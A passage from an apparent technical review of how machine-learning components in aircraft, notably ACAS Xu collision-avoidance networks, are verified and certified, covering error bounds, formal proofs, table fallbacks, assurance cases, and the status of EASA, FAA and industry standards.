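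The paper also lists 21% as the share needed to halve the margin itself, which cannot be right. Under its formula, a 21% share reduces the margin by about 11%, from 0.122 to 0.109. A simpler argument gives the same figure. Errors can occur only in the other 79% of inputs, and about 79 of the test inputs fall there, so the margin is multiplied by $\sqrt{0.79}$, or 0.89. Engineers could get the same improvement from 27 more random tests.

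Walker and Lomuscio treat the region's share as known and did not verify an actual network. In practice, engineers would estimate the share from a separate sample. If that estimate has a chance $\alpha$ of being wrong and the error bound has a chance $\delta$ of being wrong, the combined chance of being wrong is at most $\delta+\alpha(1-\delta)$, which is 9.75% when both are 5%.

For neural networks that process camera images, even thousands of local robustness proofs may cover practically none of the possible inputs, because each proof covers only images very close to one photograph.

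*Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds* (Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker, 2026) applies formal methods to the training process instead of the finished network. If replacing any one training example can change the network's loss by only a small amount, its average loss in operation will be close to its loss on the training data. The paper bounds this change by computing, through every training step, a range that contains all the weights that training could have produced.

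This gives a result for one training set, but the theory requires an average over all training sets developers might have collected. The method therefore also bounds how quickly the result can worsen as more examples change, and multiplies the result by a safety factor. With one simple choice of settings, the factor is just under 4 at 95% confidence.

The bounds are orders of magnitude tighter than earlier ones that make no approximations, and the method works for the final layer of a large language model. But the main guarantee applies to an average over possible training sets, and a product contains a network trained on just one. The guarantee is therefore better evidence for a training method than for a particular network, which engineers can assess more directly with fresh test data.

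### ACAS Xu with a table behind the network

The most complete combination so far leaves no region to statistical testing. Damour, De Grancey and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System*, use the original advisory table as the specification. Because they know the correct advisory at every table entry, they can find the network's errors before the aircraft flies:

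1. They divide the inputs into boxes with table entries at the corners. For two aircraft at the same altitude and at fixed speeds, this gives 304,000 boxes.
2. For each box, a verifier calculates which advisories the network could give. The box passes if the table gives all of these at the box's corners. A fast bound-propagation tool checks the boxes in about 15 minutes, and slower complete solvers take two to three days for those it leaves undecided.
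3. They store the table's advisories for every box that fails.
4. In flight, a conventional program looks up the current box. If the box is in the store, the aircraft uses the table's advisory, and otherwise it uses the network's.

The fallback here gives the specified answer rather than just a cautious one, and the monitor does not have to estimate when the network is wrong. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* reports that in one of the two best designs, the networks took up 122 megabytes and the stored boxes 162 kilobytes. The proof covers only the chosen speeds and aircraft at the same altitude.

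*On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026), from the German Aerospace Center, builds the same kind of hybrid for the simplified systems HorizontalCAS and VerticalCAS. It replaces the proof with a complete check of every point on a grid:

| | HorizontalCAS | VerticalCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Grid points checked | 2.2 million | 36.5 million |
| Network gives the correct advisory | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Memory for the networks | 3.2 MiB | 1.4 MiB |
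| Memory for the fallback | 1.5 MiB | 221.4 MiB |
| Memory for a plain list of all advisories, at one byte each | 2.1 MiB | 34.8 MiB |

A plain list of the correct advisories would need less memory than either hybrid, and there would be no network to verify. The last row of the table gives the list's size, calculated from the grid sizes. This is a fairer comparison than the paper's, which uses the 4,096 MiB that a table-based ACAS X would need, because ACAS X is far larger than these two systems. Much of the hybrids' extra memory comes from how the software stores the fallback for VerticalCAS. The paper estimates that a more compact format would cut the VerticalCAS total to about 20 MiB.

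Checking grid points also gives a weaker guarantee than proving a property over whole boxes of inputs. An aircraft is almost never exactly on a grid point, so the software rounds its situation to the nearest one. The horizontal grid has only 41 values for each angle, about one every 9 degrees, and the original tables interpolate between values instead of rounding. But rounding makes Bak and Tran's backward search possible. Such a search is still necessary because a system that matches its table perfectly will also repeat any mistake in the table.

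### Learning from failures

In *Verification of the learned model*, Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson advise engineers to turn requirements into both tests and provable properties, and to use counterexamples to improve the data and the training. Zheng and colleagues describe using formal constraints to guide the choice of tests, and failed tests to help correct the formal models. For example, when a proof fails for one region, testers can concentrate there, and a failed test can show that a property is missing.

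Engineers first have to find the cause of a failure. The network may be wrong, in which case they can collect more data from similar situations and retrain it. The requirement may be wrong, as with the ACAS Xu rule that 35 networks violated harmlessly. The ODD may include a condition the component was never suited to, or the reference answer may be wrong.

Retraining creates a lot of work because the tests have to start again with fresh inputs. The verifier also has to prove every region again, though this mainly takes computing time. Evidence about the fallback remains valid if the fallback's software stays the same and the monitor still sends it the same kinds of demand.

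Changing the allocation can take less work than changing the network. Suppose that one of the 6,000 tests fails, and the cause is a rare type of encounter that accounts for 0.5% of demands. Engineers could have the monitor send all such encounters to the fallback. The tested region shrinks to 28.5% of demands, the fallback's share grows to 1.5%, and the total becomes $1.675\times10^{-4}$, still within the limit. The existing proofs remain valid, but the engineers need 6,000 fresh tests of the smaller region because they chose its boundary after seeing the failure.

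An algorithm can also use failures to redraw the ODD, but people have to review the result. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance feed simulated runs of the parking car into a decision tree, a program that learns simple rules from examples. For one combination of sun angle and lighting, the published rules allow speeds up to 44 km/h, forbid speeds between 44 and 57 km/h, and allow speeds above 57 km/h except in very heavy rain. A car could therefore leave the forbidden range by accelerating. The tree probably fitted a gap or a chance pattern in the simulated data.

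Failures in service can reveal conditions that nobody simulated. If they show that a known condition has become more common, engineers can correct the shares in the sum before changing the network.

### When different methods share an error

Proof, tests and monitoring often rely on the same recordings and the same description of the operating conditions, so they may protect against each other's weaknesses less than they appear to in the worked sum. Suppose that every recorded intruder flew nearly straight. The engineers prove properties for straight flight, draw their tests from the recordings, and train the monitor to treat such encounters as normal. Then small drones that turn sharply begin to use the airspace. The monitor accepts them because their distance, angles and speed look ordinary at any one moment.

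If these drones account for one demand in 1,000 and the network fails on all of them, they add $10^{-3}$ to the failure rate, five times the limit, but the calculated total is still $1.65\times10^{-4}$. The proofs and test results are correct for the encounters they cover, and another 100,000 tests from the same recordings would not reveal the problem.

Multiplying the methods' confidence levels can hide an error they share. If proof, tests and monitoring each had an independent 5% chance of missing a dangerous condition, all three would miss it about once in 8,000 cases. But if all three rely on the same recordings, and there is a 2% chance that those recordings lack the condition, the chance that all three miss it is at least 2%, which is 160 times as high.

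Engineers can reduce the overlap by drawing test data from other airports or another type of sensor, asking a second team to list dangerous conditions from accident reports, and giving the monitor a sensor that the network does not use. They can also draw on service experience. Engineers also have to avoid counting evidence twice. If the 6,000 tests justify the prior belief in conservative Bayesian inference, those tests cannot also be the new evidence that updates it.

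An assurance case can make shared assumptions visible. It is a structured argument that starts with a claim, such as "the component fails on at most $2\times10^{-4}$ of demands", and breaks it down into smaller claims until evidence supports each one directly. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) provides a process and reusable argument patterns for ML components. Its six stages cover the component's role in the system, its safety requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) applies the process to a car's pedestrian emergency braking and reports that the process requires 34 pieces of evidence.

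For the worked sum, the top claim would have one branch for each group of inputs. The shares, the test results and the monitor's limits all depend on the assumption that the recordings represent real traffic. If engineers draw this assumption once and connect it to all three, a reviewer can see that all three lose support if it is wrong. Copying it into each branch, or leaving it in separate reports on proof and testing, hides this shared dependence and makes the argument look stronger than it is.

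An assurance case can also record doubts. The one by Damour and colleagues has 120 elements, including "defeaters", which are stated reasons why a conclusion might be false. One defeater is that agreement with the standard table data may not be enough to show that the system behaves properly. In response, they simulate complete encounters to compare the hybrid with the original table. *Toward the certification of safety-related systems using ML techniques* applies reusable argument patterns to the same system.

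An assurance case provides no way to calculate how strongly two pieces of evidence depend on each other, and Zheng and colleagues still list combining evidence as an open research problem. The case also contains only the doubts that somebody thought to record, and an assumption that everybody shares is the easiest to leave out. For example, reviewers would question the sharply turning drones only if the case stated that intruders fly straight.

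## What do regulators and standards bodies accept as evidence?

By autumn 2026, neither EASA nor the FAA had final rules for machine learning in aircraft, and the main industry standard was still a draft. Manufacturers can still apply for approval, because both regulators can agree with an applicant on the evidence for a single project.

### What is in force and what is still a draft

EASA published its current guidance on AI, Issue 02 of a "concept paper", in March 2024. It covers trained models that assist people or work alongside them. The paper isn't binding, but EASA can turn its objectives into special conditions, which are extra requirements for one product. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA has already done this for the first applications from several manufacturers.

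Binding requirements should follow from NPA 2025-07, a notice of proposed amendment that EASA released on 10 November 2025. It responds to the EU's AI Act, which obliges the European Commission to take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account when it writes aviation rules. An amendment to the Act took effect on 27 July 2026, according to ERTICO's *Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force*, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3* describes the change for aviation as a technical correction. The NPA is general. A second proposal will apply it to individual parts of aviation, according to Ryan (2026) in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*.

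In June 2026, EASA (2026) also released a draft of Issue 03 of the concept paper. The draft adds coverage of reinforcement learning, symbolic AI (which reasons from explicit knowledge) and systems that work with a remote human or no human.

| Document | Status |
|---|---|
| EASA Concept Paper, Issue 02 | Published in March 2024, not binding |
| EASA NPA 2025-07 | Comments closed in March 2026; EASA's responses still pending in September |
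| EASA Concept Paper, Proposed Issue 03 | Draft; comments closed on 12 August 2026 |
| ED-324/ARP6983, the joint industry standard | Draft; publication planned for 31 December 2026 |
| FAA issue papers, which record agreements on single projects | In use |
| ISO 21448, ISO/PAS 8800 and UL 4600, for road vehicles | Published |

### What EASA asks applicants to show

In a paper for Asian and Pacific regulators, EASA (2026) asks for evidence that a system "performs its intended function safely and reliably" within its declared operating conditions. The concept paper divides this into numbered objectives. Four subjects matter most for verification:

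| Subject | What the applicant must show | Evidence mentioned so far |
|---|---|---|
| Generalisation | Quantifiable bounds on performance with new inputs (objective LM-04) | Tests on large and varied datasets, supported by theoretical analysis |
| Robustness | Stable behaviour under small changes and in adverse conditions | Tests and robustness guarantees |
| ODD coverage | Complete, correct and representative data (objectives DM-07 and DM-08) | Checks of the data against stated requirements |
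| Operational monitoring | A way to detect worsening performance, drift and incidents | Data recorded in service |

An applicant can meet the generalisation objective by testing on a fresh test set, which gives a quantifiable bound for a network of any size. Bounds calculated from training data were almost useless for the large networks in EASA's MLEAP project, so an applicant with a camera network will probably have to rely on such a test. The resulting bound will hold only for the operational profile that the test images represent.

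The robustness objective is harder because, according to *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, the evidence must cover the entire ODD, including rare combinations of conditions. The paper correctly argues that statistical testing alone cannot meet this objective, since no finite test set covers every input. For camera images, however, proof cannot cover the whole ODD either, so regulators will have to accept partial evidence for networks that process them or refuse to approve those networks. EASA seems to lean towards accepting partial evidence. According to mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a summary of the opening chapters of Issue 03, EASA accepts that nobody can exhaustively verify a learned system and aims to limit and manage the uncertainty.

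Part of that approach is to treat the ODD as a "proxy" for traceability. Nobody can trace a network's output back to a requirement, so the applicant shows that the network produced it under conditions it was built and tested for. This link is much weaker than traceability in conventional software. For example, it can show that a sign detector was operating in weather it was built and tested for, but not that it identified the sign correctly.

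Formal methods have no guaranteed certification credit yet. Bezzecchi and colleagues list them, with runtime monitors and automatic test-data generation, among the emerging methods that EASA is exploring as acceptable means of compliance. Issue 02 leaves its list of acceptable means open, to be completed from MLEAP, certification projects and industry standards. So an engineer who has proved a property of a collision-avoidance network must still persuade the regulator, on each project, that the proof should replace some of the tests.

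EASA suggests that an AI tool may need no qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output. This may make proofs easier to use, since an AI-written proof checked by a separate program seems to meet this condition. However, 120magl's *How EASA is Building Trustworthy AI for Safer Skies*, a summary of the NPA on a drone-regulation website, lists AI verification tools without independent human checks among the exclusions. If that is accurate, a machine check alone might not be enough.

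In-service data are used mainly after approval. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, EASA says that organisations will have to define measurable performance indicators, detect deviations from them and keep traceable records. Developers may retrain a model offline and introduce the new version through a controlled change, but the model may not keep learning in service. mefby reports that Issue 03 also allows for service experience from "shadow operations". This could supply evidence before approval, though the limits on shadow operation for components that steer or brake still apply.

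### The joint standard, ED-324/ARP6983

Regulators usually state what an applicant must achieve, and an industry standard describes an accepted way to achieve it. DO-178C is such a standard for software. For machine learning, a joint committee of two standards organisations, SAE International and EUROCAE, has been working since 2019 on a document called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the US. *Open-source Stand-Alone Versatile Tensor Accelerator* (2025), a paper on an open chip design for running neural networks, expects EASA to recognise the document as a means of compliance.

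The draft presented in SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) applies to crewed and uncrewed aircraft and to air traffic management. It covers only models that developers train offline on labelled examples and then freeze, for uses up to assurance level C. It leaves reinforcement learning for a second issue, so the first issue would not cover Boeing's collision-avoidance network, which learned by trial and error, even for a low-risk use.

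Developers would follow a W-shaped process. The first V runs from the component's requirements through data collection and training to verification of the trained model. The second V covers the software and hardware that run the model, where DO-178C and DO-254 still apply. Between the two, developers must show that the model keeps its performance when they move it to the target platform. Bezzecchi and colleagues explain that engineers have to assess this after integration, because they cannot check it by examining the software or hardware items individually. Tests on the target and bounds on rounding error would both be relevant.

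The standard is behind schedule. A first ballot closed in April 2025 with about 1,800 comments. That August, the committee planned a second ballot for March 2026 and publication for June 2026. In October 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still listed the document as a draft, with a target of 31 December 2026. It listed June 2027 for the worked use cases and a separate report on reinforcement learning. Companies may therefore have the standard for six months or more before official examples of how to apply it appear. The delay also affects EASA, which wanted the standard in time to support its rulemaking.

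### The FAA and the cruise-level network

The FAA starts with individual applications and intends to write general guidance later. In its 2024 roadmap, it tells applicants to use existing processes except where these clearly fall short, and to begin with less critical functions. The applicant and the FAA settle anything new in an issue paper, which records the agreed way to show compliance.

Collins Aerospace went through this process with its Recommended Cruise Level function, which suggests an efficient altitude to the pilot. A compact neural network replaces a conventional algorithm that needs much more computation. Collins chose this function because its mistakes have minor consequences, which puts it at level D, and because the pilot decides whether to follow its advice.

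Collins began with a white paper that described the network and its ODD, the training data and process, and test results for accuracy and reliability. The FAA then agreed on a method of compliance and approved an issue paper, which applies to several of its equipment standards. Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works at Collins, present this as proof that existing processes can handle a neural network. They also stress that the network did not get easier requirements for being only one part of a larger program.

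The FAA has described six characteristics that it expects requirements for an ML system to address. The table applies them to a network of this type. The evidence column is an illustration, not a list of what Collins submitted.

| Characteristic | Question for a cruise-level network | Suitable evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | How closely does it match the expected altitudes in the data? | Comparison with the conventional algorithm |
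| Behaviour | What does it do inside and outside its ODD? | Tests in both, and a check that rejects invalid inputs |
| Expected error | How large are its errors on new flights? | A random sample of flights |
| Level of confidence | How certain is that figure? | A margin of error based on the sample size |
| Sensitivity | How far does the advice move if the temperature reading changes slightly? | Bound propagation or tests with small changes |
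| Data completeness | Do the data cover every valid input? | A grid of generated cases |

Almost every row is easy to fill because the conventional algorithm can supply the correct answer for any input, but the requirement still needs careful wording. Suppose an aircraft may cruise at 35,000 or 37,000 feet. The algorithm calculates an ideal altitude of 36,100 feet and recommends 37,000. The network calculates 35,900 feet and recommends 35,000. The network's 200-foot error changes the recommendation by 2,000 feet, although the aircraft would burn nearly the same amount of fuel at either altitude. This would count as a failure under a limit on the share of wrong recommendations, but not under a limit on wasted fuel.

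The case is a weak precedent for a sign detector, which has no conventional algorithm to supply the correct answers. Level D also does not require structural coverage measurements, which make little sense for neural networks, so the parties to the agreement did not have to decide what should replace them at higher levels.

According to Halldale's *Amazon is Shaping Your AI Training Framework*, the FAA sat in the group that helped to develop EASA's proposal, but it thinks the draft joint standard concentrates on how developers build a network and includes too little on evaluating the network they deploy. This concern is reasonable, since a carefully documented process can still produce a poor network. However, regulators also need the development records, because some weaknesses in the evidence are visible only there. For example, a test report doesn't show how many earlier versions failed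 on the same test set.

The FAA report *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026) recommends new standards and certification processes specifically for AI, going further than the roadmap, which prefers existing processes. It also assesses run-time assurance, which relies on monitors and fallbacks. The research ended in September 2024, and its recommendations do not bind the FAA.

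If the two regulators continue to differ, a manufacturer may have to prepare two sets of evidence for the same network. Bezzecchi and colleagues fear that the cost would keep machine learning out of aircraft altogether and suggest joint pilot projects and mutual acceptance of findings.

### How the car industry does it

ISO 21448 is one of three main documents that car makers have for problems ISO 26262 does not cover. It is the full standard on the safety of the intended functionality and dates from 2022. It sorts driving scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. Engineers test the known hazardous scenarios directly and search for unknown ones through varied road tests and simulation. They also set an acceptance criterion for the remaining risk and derive a validation target from it. If the criterion were one hazardous event per million hours, the zero-failure rule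 would give a target of about three million hours without such an event.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, adds guidance for AI components, including their data, training, evaluation and monitoring after release. A PAS is a preliminary standard that ISO can publish faster than a full one. UL 4600, first published in 2020, requires companies that make autonomous products to write a safety case, a structured argument like the assurance cases described earlier, and have it independently assessed. Companies choose their own methods and thresholds but have to justify them. After release, they track indicators that would show if a claim in the safety case were false. For example, if a company claims that its car misses at most one pedestrian in 10,000, it needs a way to measure misses on the road.

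This approach allows evidence to accumulate in service, and none of the three documents caps the use of ML the way the aviation drafts do. In the US, manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal standards, so no regulator reviews the safety case before sale. Aviation's approach is slower, but an independent authority examines the evidence before anyone flies with the product. The committee for the joint aviation standard drew on UL 4600, the AMLAS guidance and the white paper by Delseny and colleagues.

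### May an ML component have a failure probability?

The SAE International and EUROCAE aviation committee wants to treat a deployed model like any other software. Its presentation says that a model is either correct and qualified, possibly with known problems on record, or incorrect and not qualified, and that only the hardware running it fails at random. Pai takes the opposite position and includes the network's mistakes in the fault tree alongside hardware failures.

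There are good reasons to keep a network's failure probability separate from hardware failure rates. Unlike a hardware failure rate, it depends heavily on the operational profile. Engineers also routinely multiply the failure rates of independent hardware parts, which would be wrong for two copies of one network. Finally, developers might offer a good test score in place of careful development, a substitution that aviation doesn't permit for conventional software.

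But the probability of a miss still matters under the committee's view. The same presentation describes safety in machine learning as a matter of performance thresholds and accepted errors. Under Pai's requirement, a network that misses 9% of sign images is correct, because the limit is 10%. The only way to show that the chosen limit is safe is to calculate how often the accepted misses would leave an aircraft without an alert. A safety assessment that leaves out these misses because the model is "correct" will underestimate the hazard.

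EASA already asks for quantifiable generalisation bounds, and the FAA asks for an expected error with a level of confidence, so the remaining dispute is over how engineers may use these numbers. Allowing them in a fault tree seems reasonable if each comes with its operational profile and engineers measure how errors cluster instead of assuming independence. ISO 21448 is a partial precedent, since its validation targets can specify how often a function may behave dangerously even when all its parts work.

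### Why the limit is level C

EASA said it would not at first accept applications with ML components at level A or B. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, this is because operational experience is limited and no assurance techniques for these levels have been accepted yet. The committee for the joint standard set the same limit because its members, who include regulators, could not agree on guidance for the higher levels. Its presentation describes the limit as a guard against the uncertainty of a new technology. Of the uses that Dmitriev and colleagues considered for a sign detector, the limit would allow cockpit warnings and automatic braking at level C, but not autonomous taxiing that relies on the detector.

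The number of failure-free hours needed also supports a limit at about level C. Level C normally corresponds to major failures, for which the objective is $10^{-5}$ per flight hour. By the zero-failure rule, 300,000 hours without a failure would support that figure with 95% confidence, and 500 aircraft each flying 3,000 hours a year would accumulate them in about ten weeks. For hazardous failures, which correspond to level B, the same fleet would need 20 years without a failure, so above level C most of the confidence has to come from something other than counting failures.

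For networks with a few well-defined inputs, proof could supply the necessary evidence, which is the best argument against a uniform cap. The cap depends on the severity of a failure and ignores the strength of the evidence, so the same limit applies to the collision-avoidance hybrid by Damour and colleagues and to a camera network with no formal specification. However, the original ACAS Xu networks could let aircraft collide even though several of their properties had been proved. With so few approved products to learn from, a temporary cap for everyone is defensible, but regulators should be ready to lift it first for small networks with complete proofs.

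The cap may already be loosening slightly. 120magl reports that the NPA excludes systems whose failure could be catastrophic and uses assurance levels from AL2 to AL6. The joint standard places AL 3 alongside level C, so if the NPA uses the same scale, its AL2 would correspond to level B, one step above the standard's limit. According to mefby, Issue 03 also proposes a "net safety benefit", under which a board at EASA could lower an AI system's required assurance level by one step if the system demonstrably makes operations safer overall, though never for the most catastrophic failures. Depending on the detailed limits, a level B function might then be developed at level C and fall within the cap.

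By contrast, the European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, argues in Halldale's article that AI must meet the same standards as any other aircraft system, and that "black box" systems whose decisions nobody can follow are unsuitable on board. Applied strictly, this position would rule out most deep networks at any assurance level, however well they performed in tests.
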